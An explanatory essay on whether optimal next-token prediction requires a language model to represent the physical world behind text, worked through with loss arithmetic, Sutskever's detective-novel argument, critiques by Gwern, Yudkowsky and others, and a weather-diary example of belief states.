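# Whether optimal next-token prediction requires modeling the physical world behind text

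## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by running it over large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. The procedure makes no reference to what the text describes. Models that start out this way can still answer questions about chemistry, street plans and the weather, and researchers disagree about what they must have learned in training. Some, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argue that predicting text as well as possible requires a model to represent the reality that writers describe. Others reply that a model only has to match the text, which records descriptions and beliefs that may be mistaken or leave out facts.

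Someone might write in January, "The thermometer on the porch read minus ten all night, and this morning the water in the dog's bowl was ..." Most people would continue with "frozen" or "solid" because water freezes well above minus ten. A predictor that gives those words a high probability might contain something that works like this fact, connecting temperatures to the states of water. It might also contain only a tally of how often "minus ten" and "frozen" appear together. Either would be enough for this sentence. If the bowl held vodka, which stays liquid at minus ten, the tally would mislead unless it also covered vodka. Much of the dispute is about how far such a tally can be extended before it amounts to a model of the physical facts.

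### Tokens, bits and the entropy floor

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Frozen" might be one token and "thermometer" two or three. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

The score for each prediction is the surprise, in bits, of the token that came next. This surprise is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave that token. It is one bit when q is 1/2, two bits when q is 1/4, three bits when q is 1/8, and zero when q is 1. The average surprise over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training consists of reducing it.

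Suppose half of all writers who begin the sentence about the dog's bowl continue it with "frozen", a quarter with "solid", an eighth with "ice" and an eighth with "gone". One predictor matches these frequencies exactly. Another ignores the thermometer and spreads its probability over words that usually describe dog bowls.

| Next word | Share of writers | Matching predictor | Predictor that ignores the temperature |
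|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| solid | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| ice | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| gone | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| **Average surprise** | | **1.75 bits** | **2.875 bits** |

The matching predictor still incurs 1.75 bits, because writers differ and the text so far does not show which word this writer will pick. That remainder is the entropy of the text, a floor that no predictor can get below. Ignoring the temperature costs a further 1.125 bits. This is the excess, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a better predictor can remove it. If p(w) is the true probability of the word w and q(w) the predictor's, the split is

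Σ p(w) log₂ 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log₂ 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)/q(w)

with the loss on the left, the entropy first on the right and the excess after it. The excess is never negative, and it is zero only where q equals p.

Nobody knows p for real text, so the loss alone is not enough to determine how much of it is excess. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes this point about the loss on any given word, noting that separating the entropy from the excess would require asking humans. The closest substitute is the lowest loss that any available model reaches. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method to get about 0.71 bits per byte for its own collection of text, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. Since every model's loss is the entropy plus some excess, 0.71 is an upper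 bound on the entropy. The true entropy could be a good deal lower, and the difference could come partly from facts about the world that no model in the comparison had learned.

### The optimal predictor and the trained model

For any preceding text, the optimal predictor assigns each possible next token its true conditional probability, so its excess is zero. A trained model is a network of limited size, trained for a finite time on a finite sample, and it only approximates the optimum.

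An optimal predictor is defined by its outputs, whatever process produces them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a hand-written table that pairs every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board. The table would never be wrong, but few people would say it has a model of the game. In principle, a table listing every possible opening of a text with the right probabilities for the next token would likewise be an optimal predictor, so low loss by itself does not entail an inner model of anything. Such a table could not exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different openings of only twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An argument that prediction *requires* an inner model therefore needs a second premise, about limited memory or limited data,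 that favors compact rules over a table.

The objective does not rule out an inner model either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, compares next-token prediction to natural selection, which shaped human brains for reproduction even though people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. One of its examples comes from Anthropic researchers who traced how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates those curves to compare quantities. Training produced this mechanism for counting characters even though no token in the text states the count. However, a character count is a fact about the page, which is very different from a physical fact such as the freezing point of water. The essay also suggests that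 the inside of such a network probably looks like a world model. The line-break example makes this conjecture more plausible but does not establish it.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a more exact account of what optimal prediction requires. Dalla Riva considers a predictor that receives the text so far and a label for the state of the world. A coarse system of labels gives some states the same label. He proves that the lowest loss attainable with a given system of labels is the entropy that would remain if the predictor were given the exact state, plus a penalty for grouping states that lead to different text.

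Suppose the dog's bowl is equally likely to be plain or electrically heated, and the writer will describe the water as "frozen" if it is plain and "liquid" if it is heated. A model that labels the two cases separately can predict that word with zero loss, while a model that gives them the same label can do no better than assign each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit. But if the household was asleep when the water froze, and no text depends on whether that happened at two o'clock or three, giving those two states the same label doesn't increase the loss. Separate labels reduce the loss only when the difference between the states affects the text the model trains on.

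This theorem is easy to over-read, because its floor is the entropy that remains once the state of the world is given, which is less than or equal to the entropy of the text described above. A predictor that sees only the text has no label for the heater. Unless an earlier sentence mentions a heater, the predictor can't recover the bit, and can at most hold a set of probabilities over the possible states, called its belief state.

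Dalla Riva also states that the result describes the target of training and does not guarantee that a network reaches it. When a network is under pressure to stay simple, the theory predicts that it will first drop the distinctions that reduce loss the least. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar, spelling, names and the writer's habits, while a physical fact, such as one about ice, may improve prediction in only one sentence out of many thousands. A trained model may therefore lack a distinction that the optimal predictor must draw. Conversely, finding a map of some system in a trained model shows that training can produce one, but not that optimal prediction requires it.

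### From the world to the page

The frozen bowl affects the sentence about it through a person. After the temperature falls and the water freezes, the owner looks out, forms a belief about the bowl, and decides whether it is worth mentioning. The owner then picks some words, and only those words reach the training data.

Li and colleagues describe a similar chain for neural networks in general, running from a world, through a process of observation, to the data that process yields. Their leading example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single unit in the network, since known as the sentiment neuron, whose activity tracked whether a review was favorable. The "world" in this example includes the reviewers and their feelings, and the unit models a state of mind. The product under review is one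 link further back in the chain, so evidence that a network represents writers does not by itself show that it represents the things they write about.

The loss depends only on the words, not on the events that led to them. Suppose the owner glances through a misted window and mistakes a skin of ice on the bowl for a solid block. The sentence will then contain "solid", and a predictor that favors "solid" will score better than one that favors an accurate description. Physical facts help prediction only to the extent that they shape what people believe and choose to write. They may still help a great deal, since people usually look at the bowl before describing it.

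Recent models learn partly from text generated by earlier models, which had themselves learned from text. This adds a step between people's beliefs about the world and the words a new model is trained on. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, the company trained that model partly on material generated by its own earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

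### Encoding a fact, using it, carrying it over

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and predictors of physical dynamics among the things called world models, and notes that any model captures selected properties and need not reproduce every detail. For the question about text, a world model is an internal representation of world states and how they change. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work.

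People who say that a language model models the world may mean that it encodes facts, that it uses them, or that it can apply them to a new task. These are separate claims that require different experiments.

A model *encodes* a fact if a researcher can read the fact off its internal activity. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on that activity. Probes can overstate what a network has learned, for two reasons. The internal activity of a large network has thousands of dimensions, so a simple function will often pick out a simple fact that the rest of the network never uses. The fact may also have been in the input already. If the model has just read the words "minus ten", a probe that recovers the temperature shows little about what the model has learned. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function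 cannot extract the same fact directly from the input.

A model *uses* a fact if changing its encoding of the fact changes its output in the way a change in the fact should. Evidence of use comes from interventions. When Radford's group held the sentiment neuron at one value while the network was generating text, it wrote negative reviews, and at another value it wrote positive ones. A probe alone could not have shown this effect. The neuron did not determine the next character, which depends on much besides sentiment, and Li and colleagues consider it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with assorted shortcuts. A successful intervention shows that the encoding contributes to the output but gives little information about how much of the network's accuracy depends on it.

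*Carrying a fact over* means getting the right result on a task that the training text did not pose. For example, a model that completes the sentence about the dog's bowl might also work out how much room to leave in a bottle of water before freezing it. Only new tasks can test this, and low loss on familiar text is a poor predictor of the results. Li and colleagues remark that arguments over world models often come down to whether good performance has any chance of extending beyond the cases tested.

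Dalla Riva's theory shows how the extension can fail even at the optimum. If two states of the world never lead to different training text, a model can treat them as the same and still have zero excess. A new task that depends on the difference will then expose this failure to distinguish them. Prompting cannot fix this if a model with fixed weights gives identical outputs for the two states under every prompt. In the experiments that accompany the theory, the states were languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. As Dalla Riva widened the range of contexts, the number of groups that could be distinguished from the text rose from one to two, then three, then five. The distinctions a model can learn from text therefore depend on the corpus, and training on the narrow range of contexts would not have rewarded a model for drawing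 the later ones.

### Why frontier models are weak evidence about text alone

The most capable models of 2026 solve hard physical problems, but this doesn't settle whether predicting text requires modeling the physical world, because these models learned from much more than text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was trained on over ten trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the audio and video was supplied as text (transcripts, captions or metadata), but the images include natural scenes, objects and diagrams. The model could therefore have learned physical facts, such as what a frozen bowl is like, from images rather than text.

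Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, similarly lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for the first stage of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data by origin, as public, private and synthetic. It doesn't break the data down into text and images, though it reports the model's results on multimodal tests.

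Training also continues after next-token prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces long chains of reasoning, tries different strategies and learns to recognize its mistakes. Google also lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data for its Gemini models. Reinforcement learning rewards results, such as a correct answer or a program that runs, while next-token prediction rewards matching what somebody wrote. After enough reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities are no longer estimates of how a typical writer would continue.

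A frontier model that reasons correctly about ice may have learned to do so from text, images, rewards for right answers, or some mixture that nobody has disentangled. Its mistakes are just as hard to attribute, because it was never an optimal predictor of text. Experiments on networks trained only on text, or only on written lists of game moves, rule out images and rewards as causes.

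## The detective novel: why better prediction might need a model of events

Sutskever's best-known argument for inner models of the world is an example about a detective novel, which he gave on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (October 2022). In the example, a system has read a mystery up to the last page, where the detective is about to announce the culprit and the next word is a name. Sutskever said a very good predictor might narrow the name down to two or three candidates, but only by going deep into the meaning of the novel. He called the argument intuitive and noted that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, whereas how well a network guesses the next word is easy to measure.

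Sutskever told the story again in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes text as a projection of the world and says that more accurate prediction gives a network a higher-resolution picture of it. NVIDIA's own account of the event, *AI Opener* (2023), quotes him as saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

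Sutskever gave the fullest version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Patel asked whether next-token prediction could ever take a model beyond human performance. Sutskever answered that to predict the next token well, a model has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that to compress the statistics of human writing well, a model must work out what in the world creates them. Prediction is tied to compression because a predictor can be used to store a text in about as many bits as its total surprisal on that text, so better prediction means a smaller file.

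He did not lay this out formally, but his remarks amount to roughly the following argument:

1. Events in the world, and the people who live through them and write about them, produce text.
2. The next word therefore sometimes depends on facts about those events or people that the text has not stated. The criminal's name is such a word.
3. A predictor with a low enough loss gives a high probability even to words like this, wherever the earlier text contains enough clues.
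4. There are too many such words to memorize, so a predictor of limited size can only manage this by representing the events and people behind them.
5. A predictor with a low enough loss therefore represents the events and people that produced the text.

Few people would deny that events and people produce text, or that some words depend on unstated facts. The claim about memorization is more open to doubt, because a predictor might also use many rough rules that are neither a memorized table nor a model of events. The conclusion also doesn't distinguish events from people. When Sutskever explained his reasoning to Patel, he talked about people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas a model could deduce from their writing. A network might represent authors in some detail but physical events hardly at all.

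### Gwern and the last bits

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had made a more detailed case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The essay follows a language model's loss, measured in bits per character, as it falls during training.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing, so every possible byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
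| 3 to 4 | which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| just under 3 | which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | enough style and consistency to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | what people achieve when they do the same task |

Prediction improves less as a model learns harder things. In one of Gwern's examples, a model must predict whether a woman named Janelle ate ice cream because "she" or "he" likes sweet things. A model that doesn't know which pronoun goes with the name loses one bit by guessing. Over a sentence of about seventy characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, even though no fluent reader would make the mistake. Errors such as a dead character speaking again ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. Gwern concludes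 that the last bits of improvement require the deepest understanding. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and style, many of its remaining errors are about cause and effect, common sense and other people's intentions, as when it predicts that ice cream will melt in a freezer.

The essay also gives a reason to expect networks to learn rules instead of memorizing. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space a general method of addition would take up, so memorizing is easier early in training. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and as examples accumulate, addition itself eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the data. This argument supports the claim about memorization well where a short, exact rule exists, but less well for problems like working out which of twelve guests could have reached the library by nine o'clock, which depends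 on many small facts about houses, clocks and people.

A problem with the argument from the last bits is that the loss is an average. Two models can have the same loss but be good at predicting different parts of the text. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string as well as a person does, but a model can match people on average without matching them on every string. The best models' 0.71 bits per byte is already close to Gwern's figure for people, although the two numbers come from different texts. A model could reach the human average through a superhuman memory for names, quotations and spellings while doing worse than a child on the ice cream example.

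Gwern also had doubts, admitting that the argument "feels too much like a magic trick". Gwern worried that learning the subtle things might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing surface facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it kept improving as OpenAI made it larger. That improvement is evidence about what training does in practice, which the definition of loss alone can't establish.

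### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing isn't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, as is often claimed. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them to get 3,233, but a predictor reads 3,233 first and has to find the factors. A computer can multiply two primes several hundred digits long in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

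Yudkowsky's other cases are closer to ordinary writing. Scientists write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate the results from the methods. A journalist reports yesterday's events, which perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. Some writers spend days on a passage that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of computing steps for each. Predicting exactly which mistake a person will make also takes more skill than making it.

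The results section of a scientific paper is a better example than the detective novel of why predicting text might require modeling the physical world. If a chemist reports that a compound melted at 114 degrees, the number came from measuring the compound, not from an author trying to surprise the reader. A model of how molecular structure affects melting points would directly improve the prediction of that number. Papers don't match the physical world perfectly, since they contain errors and leave out failed experiments, and Beren Millidge has argued more generally that the best prediction can differ from the truth.

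Predicting the prime factors of a product and predicting a melting point from a methods section are hard for different reasons. A product determines its prime factors, so the optimal predictor would give the right factors a probability of one. A trained network that can't compute them in the steps available has to spread its probability over many numbers, which raises its loss. The methods section, however, may not contain enough information to determine the melting point, in which case even the optimal predictor can only assign probabilities to possible values. Knowing chemistry narrows the range of likely values, but the remaining uncertainty is part of the text's entropy, which no predictor can remove.

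Yudkowsky also said that GPTs train on a task that is harder than "being an actual human". Several readers objected. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter called the comparison a type error. The commenter argued that human brains also predict what they will see and hear next, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel in describing a neuroscience theory that the brain builds its model of the world by predicting its next sensation. The commenter said a fair comparison has to specify how well each task must be done. People predict their senses well enough to live but could not predict text as well as GPT-4 did, and it is unclear how to rank the two.

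Yudkowsky agreed that the broader comparison would be false, but replied that he had meant something narrower. He was answering people who thought that imitating human text could never require abilities humans lack. The objection doesn't refute this narrower claim, because the prime numbers alone establish it. The claim means that training can keep rewarding improvement past the human level, but not that any network will improve that far. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he too thought of GPT as a predictor, but that the loss function alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking.

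### The price of a name

Suppose the detective's last word is the culprit's name, the novel has twelve suspects, and a predictor that has followed none of the plot considers them equally likely. Its loss on the right name is then log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The table compares this with the loss of better-informed predictors, and averages each reduction over a novel of 100,000 tokens.

| What the predictor has worked out | Probability of the right name | Surprise (bits) | Saving (bits) | Saving per token of the novel |
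|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/12 | 3.58 | 0 | 0 |
| it is one of three people | 1/3 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 0.000020 |
| it is one of two people | 1/2 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 0.000026 |
| it is almost certainly this person | 0.95 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 0.000035 |

Solving the murder therefore reduces the average loss on the book by about 0.000035 bits per token. This slightly overstates the benefit, because a calibrated predictor that gives one name 95% probability will be wrong in one novel out of twenty, and its loss on the true name will then be nearly 8 bits. The average saving over many novels is about 3.1 bits per novel.

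For comparison, a rule of grammar that saved a tenth of a bit on one token in ten would lower the average loss by 0.01 bits per token, almost 300 times as much as solving the murder. In a compressed collection of ten thousand such novels, a general skill at spotting murderers would save about 31,000 bits, or roughly four kilobytes, on those final names. If a programmer had to store the skill alongside the novels and it took up more than four kilobytes, it would use more space than it saved on the names. Developers do not train networks to minimize this combined size, but the comparison shows how weak the incentive from a single word is.

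Memorizing the murderer's name for each novel takes about as many bits as it saves, so only a skill that carries over from one book to the next can produce a net saving. Such a skill can also help in every chapter, because a predictor that tracks who is dead, who is in the library and who has seen the letter will better predict verbs, pronouns and dialogue. The figure of 0.000035 therefore greatly understates the incentive to represent people, rooms and common objects.

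Knowing a rare physical fact improves average prediction very little. Suppose the murderer's alibi depends on how long a candle takes to burn down. Novels often mention candles, but very few contain a word that is easier to predict if you know the burning rate. If such a word appeared once in a thousand novels and knowing the rate saved two bits there, the average gain would be 0.00000002 bits per token. On Dalla Riva's theory, a network under pressure to stay simple drops this kind of distinction first.

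The blogger nostalgebraist (2021) made a similar point in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply to Gwern and others. Nostalgebraist accepts that more computing power and data will keep reducing the loss, that the loss might eventually fall to the entropy of text, and that a model which got there would have a large share of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubts that models will gain those abilities fast enough to matter. In the worst case, most of them would emerge only during a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from sampling noise.

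Average loss is a poor way to tell whether a model has learned a particular fact. Identifying the murderer, for example, would lower the average by only 0.000035 bits per token. If the surprise varies by about three bits from one token to the next, and researchers score two models on separate samples of text, they would need tens of billions of tokens in each sample to detect that difference. They would need only a few dozen novels if they looked just at the word after the detective's announcement.

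nostalgebraist also describes how the loss spreads ability around. Because surprise is a logarithm, raising the probability of the right answer helps most where it was low. Going from 1/12 to about 0.18 saves 1.1 bits, while an equal step from 0.85 to 0.95 saves only 0.16. The post infers that a growing model will become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. For the detective novel, this means that a decent hunch brings in most of the reward, and that the step from a hunch to a proof earns very little.

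The post's forecasts have not held up. It predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and its author no longer endorsed all of it by the time it was published. But later progress came partly from images and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that small reductions in text loss were enough to produce it.

In a comment under the post, a writer called janus explained how a small gain per token can make a useless model useful. If a task takes 100 tokens and the model has a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake on each, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than one time in three, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. But next-token training rewards learning a fact only for the bits it saves in the training text, even if that fact would prevent a long chain of reasoning from failing.

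### Near and distant parts of the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a predictor of what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is everything between the world and the training data, from people posting online to the software that collects and filters their posts. A good predictor has to model both the camera and the part of the world in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a large model would represent only the author of a text, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings.

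Hubinger and colleagues do not expect a model to represent the whole world equally well, though. Each added detail improves prediction less than the one before, so they think a model will probably simulate the writer's immediate environment in detail and distant or causally remote things more crudely. For example, it might represent the kitchen where someone is writing a recipe much more accurately than the power station that runs the oven. This expectation fits the arithmetic above, but they do not report an experiment to support it.

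A fact's distance from text depends on how strongly it affects what people write. The boiling point of water at sea level appears in recipes and textbooks, while the layout of pipes under a street affects almost nothing anyone writes until one bursts. A huge amount of text can partly make up for weak effects. Sutskever told Huang that even visual facts leak slowly into text, and that a network reading trillions of words can learn things that would be very hard to learn from a few billion.

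### Who chose the murderer?

In a detective novel, unlike a recipe or a results section, the author alone decides what happened, including who the murderer is. A predictor can therefore use patterns in authors' choices to narrow down the suspects. The murderer has usually appeared early in the book and is seldom the first person the police suspect. If such patterns cut twelve equally likely suspects to three, they remove two of the roughly 3.6 bits of uncertainty about the murderer's identity before the predictor uses any clues.

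Events still matter to a predictor that knows the genre. Authors who play fair plant enough clues for a careful reader to work out the answer, so they have to reason about candles, locked doors and train times themselves. Gaining the remaining 1.5 bits may depend on following that reasoning. But the right prediction depends on how the author thinks a candle burns, even if the author is wrong.

*WHODUNIT* (2025) tests whether a model can name the culprit in published mystery stories. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a later benchmark of detective reasoning, the stories have a median length of about 220 pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o named the culprit correctly in 84% of them. When researchers replaced the characters' names, its score fell by about one to three percent. So the model did more than recall a famous name, but it could still have recognized the plot and matched the new names to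 the old roles.

*WORTH Benchmark* (2026) criticizes the test because models may have read the classic novels, endings included, during training, and because a correct name doesn't show which evidence led to it. A model could also name the culprit from the text around the reveal, without having followed any of the clues. In an extract in *WHODUNIT* from Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity," for example, Sherlock Holmes announces that he has caught his man, and Mr. Windibank turns white and looks about him like a rat in a trap.

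Shorter and less familiar puzzles were harder for models of that generation. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved fewer than 40% of the mysteries, well below human performance. *Watson & Holmes* describes those puzzles as multiple-choice cases of around 1,200 words. The novels' fame might explain the gap between 40% and 84%, but the two tests also differ in model, length and format, and both models are long out of date.

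A more informative test would use an unpublished story and change one physical detail. The candle is four inches long at midnight in one version and two inches long in the other, so each version breaks a different suspect's alibi. Everything else stays the same, including the order in which the suspects appear and the tone of their descriptions. A model relying only on knowledge of the genre would give the same answer both times. If the model's probability shifted to the right name in each version, it would be using a fact about how candles burn.

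### Sutskever on generalization in 2025

By November 2025 Sutskever sounded less impressed by what training had produced. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He said today's models are like a more extreme version of a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student, who does well after 100 hours, will probably have the better career. He added that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

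The 2023 claim was about what a model must understand if it predicts well enough, so none of this contradicts it. A network that predicts less well, or whose behavior comes from later reinforcement learning, can fall short of that understanding without refuting the claim. Sutskever did not withdraw the claim either. In the same interview, he described the data for next-token training as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", almost the same image he had used with Huang.

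The remarks weaken the inference from low loss to a general model of events. If networks with very low loss still fail on simple variations of familiar problems, they may have reached that loss by covering an enormous number of cases, with less general understanding than the argument about memorization would lead us to expect. Sutskever raised a similar possibility when he wondered whether a model makes its mistakes on subjects that its training data happened to support less well. He added that it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on that data.

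The remarks are more relevant to another claim he made in 2023, when he told Patel that a good enough predictor could work out what a person with far greater insight than anyone in its data would do. To do this, a model must extend what it has learned to a case that no text records. Two years later, he found that ability lacking.

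## The weather diary: what exact prediction must keep track of

It is hard to check what an optimal predictor of a detective novel would have to represent, because nobody can write down the true probabilities. For a simple enough text, we can work it out with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a diarist writes one word a day, either "umbrella" or "walk". The probability of "umbrella" is 0.8 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days. Each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 0.9. The predictor's only input is the words.

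### One umbrella

Before the first entry, rain and dry weather are equally likely, so the chance that the first word is "umbrella" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the diarist does write "umbrella", Bayes' rule gives the probability of rain that day as the share of this 0.45 that comes from rainy days:

P(rain today) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.45 = 0.889

Rain tomorrow could be today's rain continuing or a dry spell ending:

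P(rain tomorrow) = 0.889 × 0.9 + 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.811

P("umbrella" tomorrow) = 0.811 × 0.8 + 0.189 × 0.1 = 0.668

The same steps work after any entry. Let b be the probability of rain on a given day, given only the entries before it. Then

P("umbrella") = 0.1 + 0.7b

next day's b, after "umbrella" = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8b / (0.1 + 0.7b)

next day's b, after "walk" = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2b / (0.9 − 0.7b)

These three formulas are a complete optimal predictor of the diary, and b is the predictor's belief state. One number is enough because the probability of dry weather is always 1 − b. After two entries, the formulas give four different predictions.

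| First two entries | Rain on day three | "Umbrella" on day three |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella, umbrella | 0.877 | 0.714 |
| walk, umbrella | 0.678 | 0.575 |
| umbrella, walk | 0.491 | 0.443 |
| walk, walk | 0.154 | 0.208 |

A predictor that uses only the last word would treat the first two rows alike, and one that only counts umbrellas would treat the middle two alike, so neither can be exact. Every exact predictor needs b, because the first formula can be inverted. Subtracting 0.1 from the exact probability of "umbrella" and dividing by 0.7 gives the probability of rain. An exact predictor's output therefore contains the belief state, even if nobody designed a part of the predictor to hold it.

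The optimal predictor keeps track of the probability of rain given the diary so far, not the weather itself. On one dry day in ten the diarist takes an umbrella anyway, and if that happens on the first day, the predictor raises the probability of rain to 0.889 although the sky is clear. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* makes the same general distinction between the hidden states of a process and the states of its predictor. Predicting this diary exactly takes far more states than producing it. There are only two kinds of weather, but after twenty days there are about a million possible diaries, and nearly every one leads to a different probability of rain.

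### A wind that leaves no trace

Now add a wind that blows from the north or the south and changes direction with probability 0.1 each day. It has no effect on the rain, and the diarist pays no attention to it. The world now has four states instead of two, and a predictor could hold a probability for each. But the chance of "umbrella" is

0.8 × [P(rain, north) + P(rain, south)] + 0.1 × [P(dry, north) + P(dry, south)]

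and only the two sums matter. The wind doesn't affect how those sums change from one day to the next either, so a predictor that ignores it has exactly the same loss as one that includes it. A predictor that did keep a probability for the north wind would have to leave it at one half forever, since no diary contains any evidence about it.

Suppose instead that rain lasts longer when the wind blows from the north. The diarist still never mentions the wind, but a long run of umbrellas is now evidence for a north wind, and a north wind makes further umbrellas more likely. The optimal predictor has to keep track of both the rain and the wind. A fact can therefore matter to prediction without appearing in the text, if it changes the probabilities of the words that do appear.

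### Which pasts a predictor may treat alike

Computational mechanics, a branch of the study of complex systems, has a general version of this result. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call two pasts equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | past A) = P(future | past B), for all futures

A causal state is a set of pasts that are equivalent in this sense. "Umbrella, walk" and "walk, umbrella" belong to different causal states of the diary. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. They also proved that, except for pasts with probability zero, any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well can only split causal states into smaller groups. The causal states need less memory than any other grouping that predicts equally well.

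An optimal predictor therefore needs to distinguish two pasts only if they lead to different futures. By the same reasoning, exact predictions of the legal next turns on a finite street map determine the map.

The theorem covers the whole future, and two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. A reader who instead sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely. The digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first reader, but has a three-in-four chance of being 1 for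 the second.

A predictor that merged "01" with "10" would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the digit after that. This is why training on the next token alone can reward a network for keeping information about the distant future. A recurrent network must keep this information because it carries forward only its internal state and can't recover what it discards. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens within its window, and Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious that the same reasoning applies to it.

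*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) considers only the next token and gives the exact increase in log loss when a predictor merges pasts that call for different next-token probabilities. The increase is the average KL divergence between the right probabilities for each past and the blended probabilities for the group. In the diary, a predictor that counts umbrellas over the last two days blends probabilities of 0.575 and 0.443 into 0.509. This adds about 0.012 bits of loss each time one of those two pasts occurs, or 0.004 bits per entry on average.

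Accurate prediction requires using the right distinctions correctly as well as keeping them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) splits a model's excess loss into the information that its internal representation has lost and the errors it makes in using what remains. Suppose a predictor correctly gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.811 but wrongly assumes that the diarist takes an umbrella on only 60% of rainy days. It will give "umbrella" a probability of 0.506 instead of 0.668, which raises its expected loss by 0.078 bits.

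Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs assume a stationary process, one whose probabilities don't change over time, and a predictor that knows those probabilities exactly. Neither assumption holds for ordinary language. The term "causal states" can also mislead, because these states are groups of texts and, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text. If the diarist followed a forecast that switched between "rain" and "dry" at the same rate as the weather, the diary would have the same probabilities, but an optimal predictor's b would describe the forecast rather than the actual weather.

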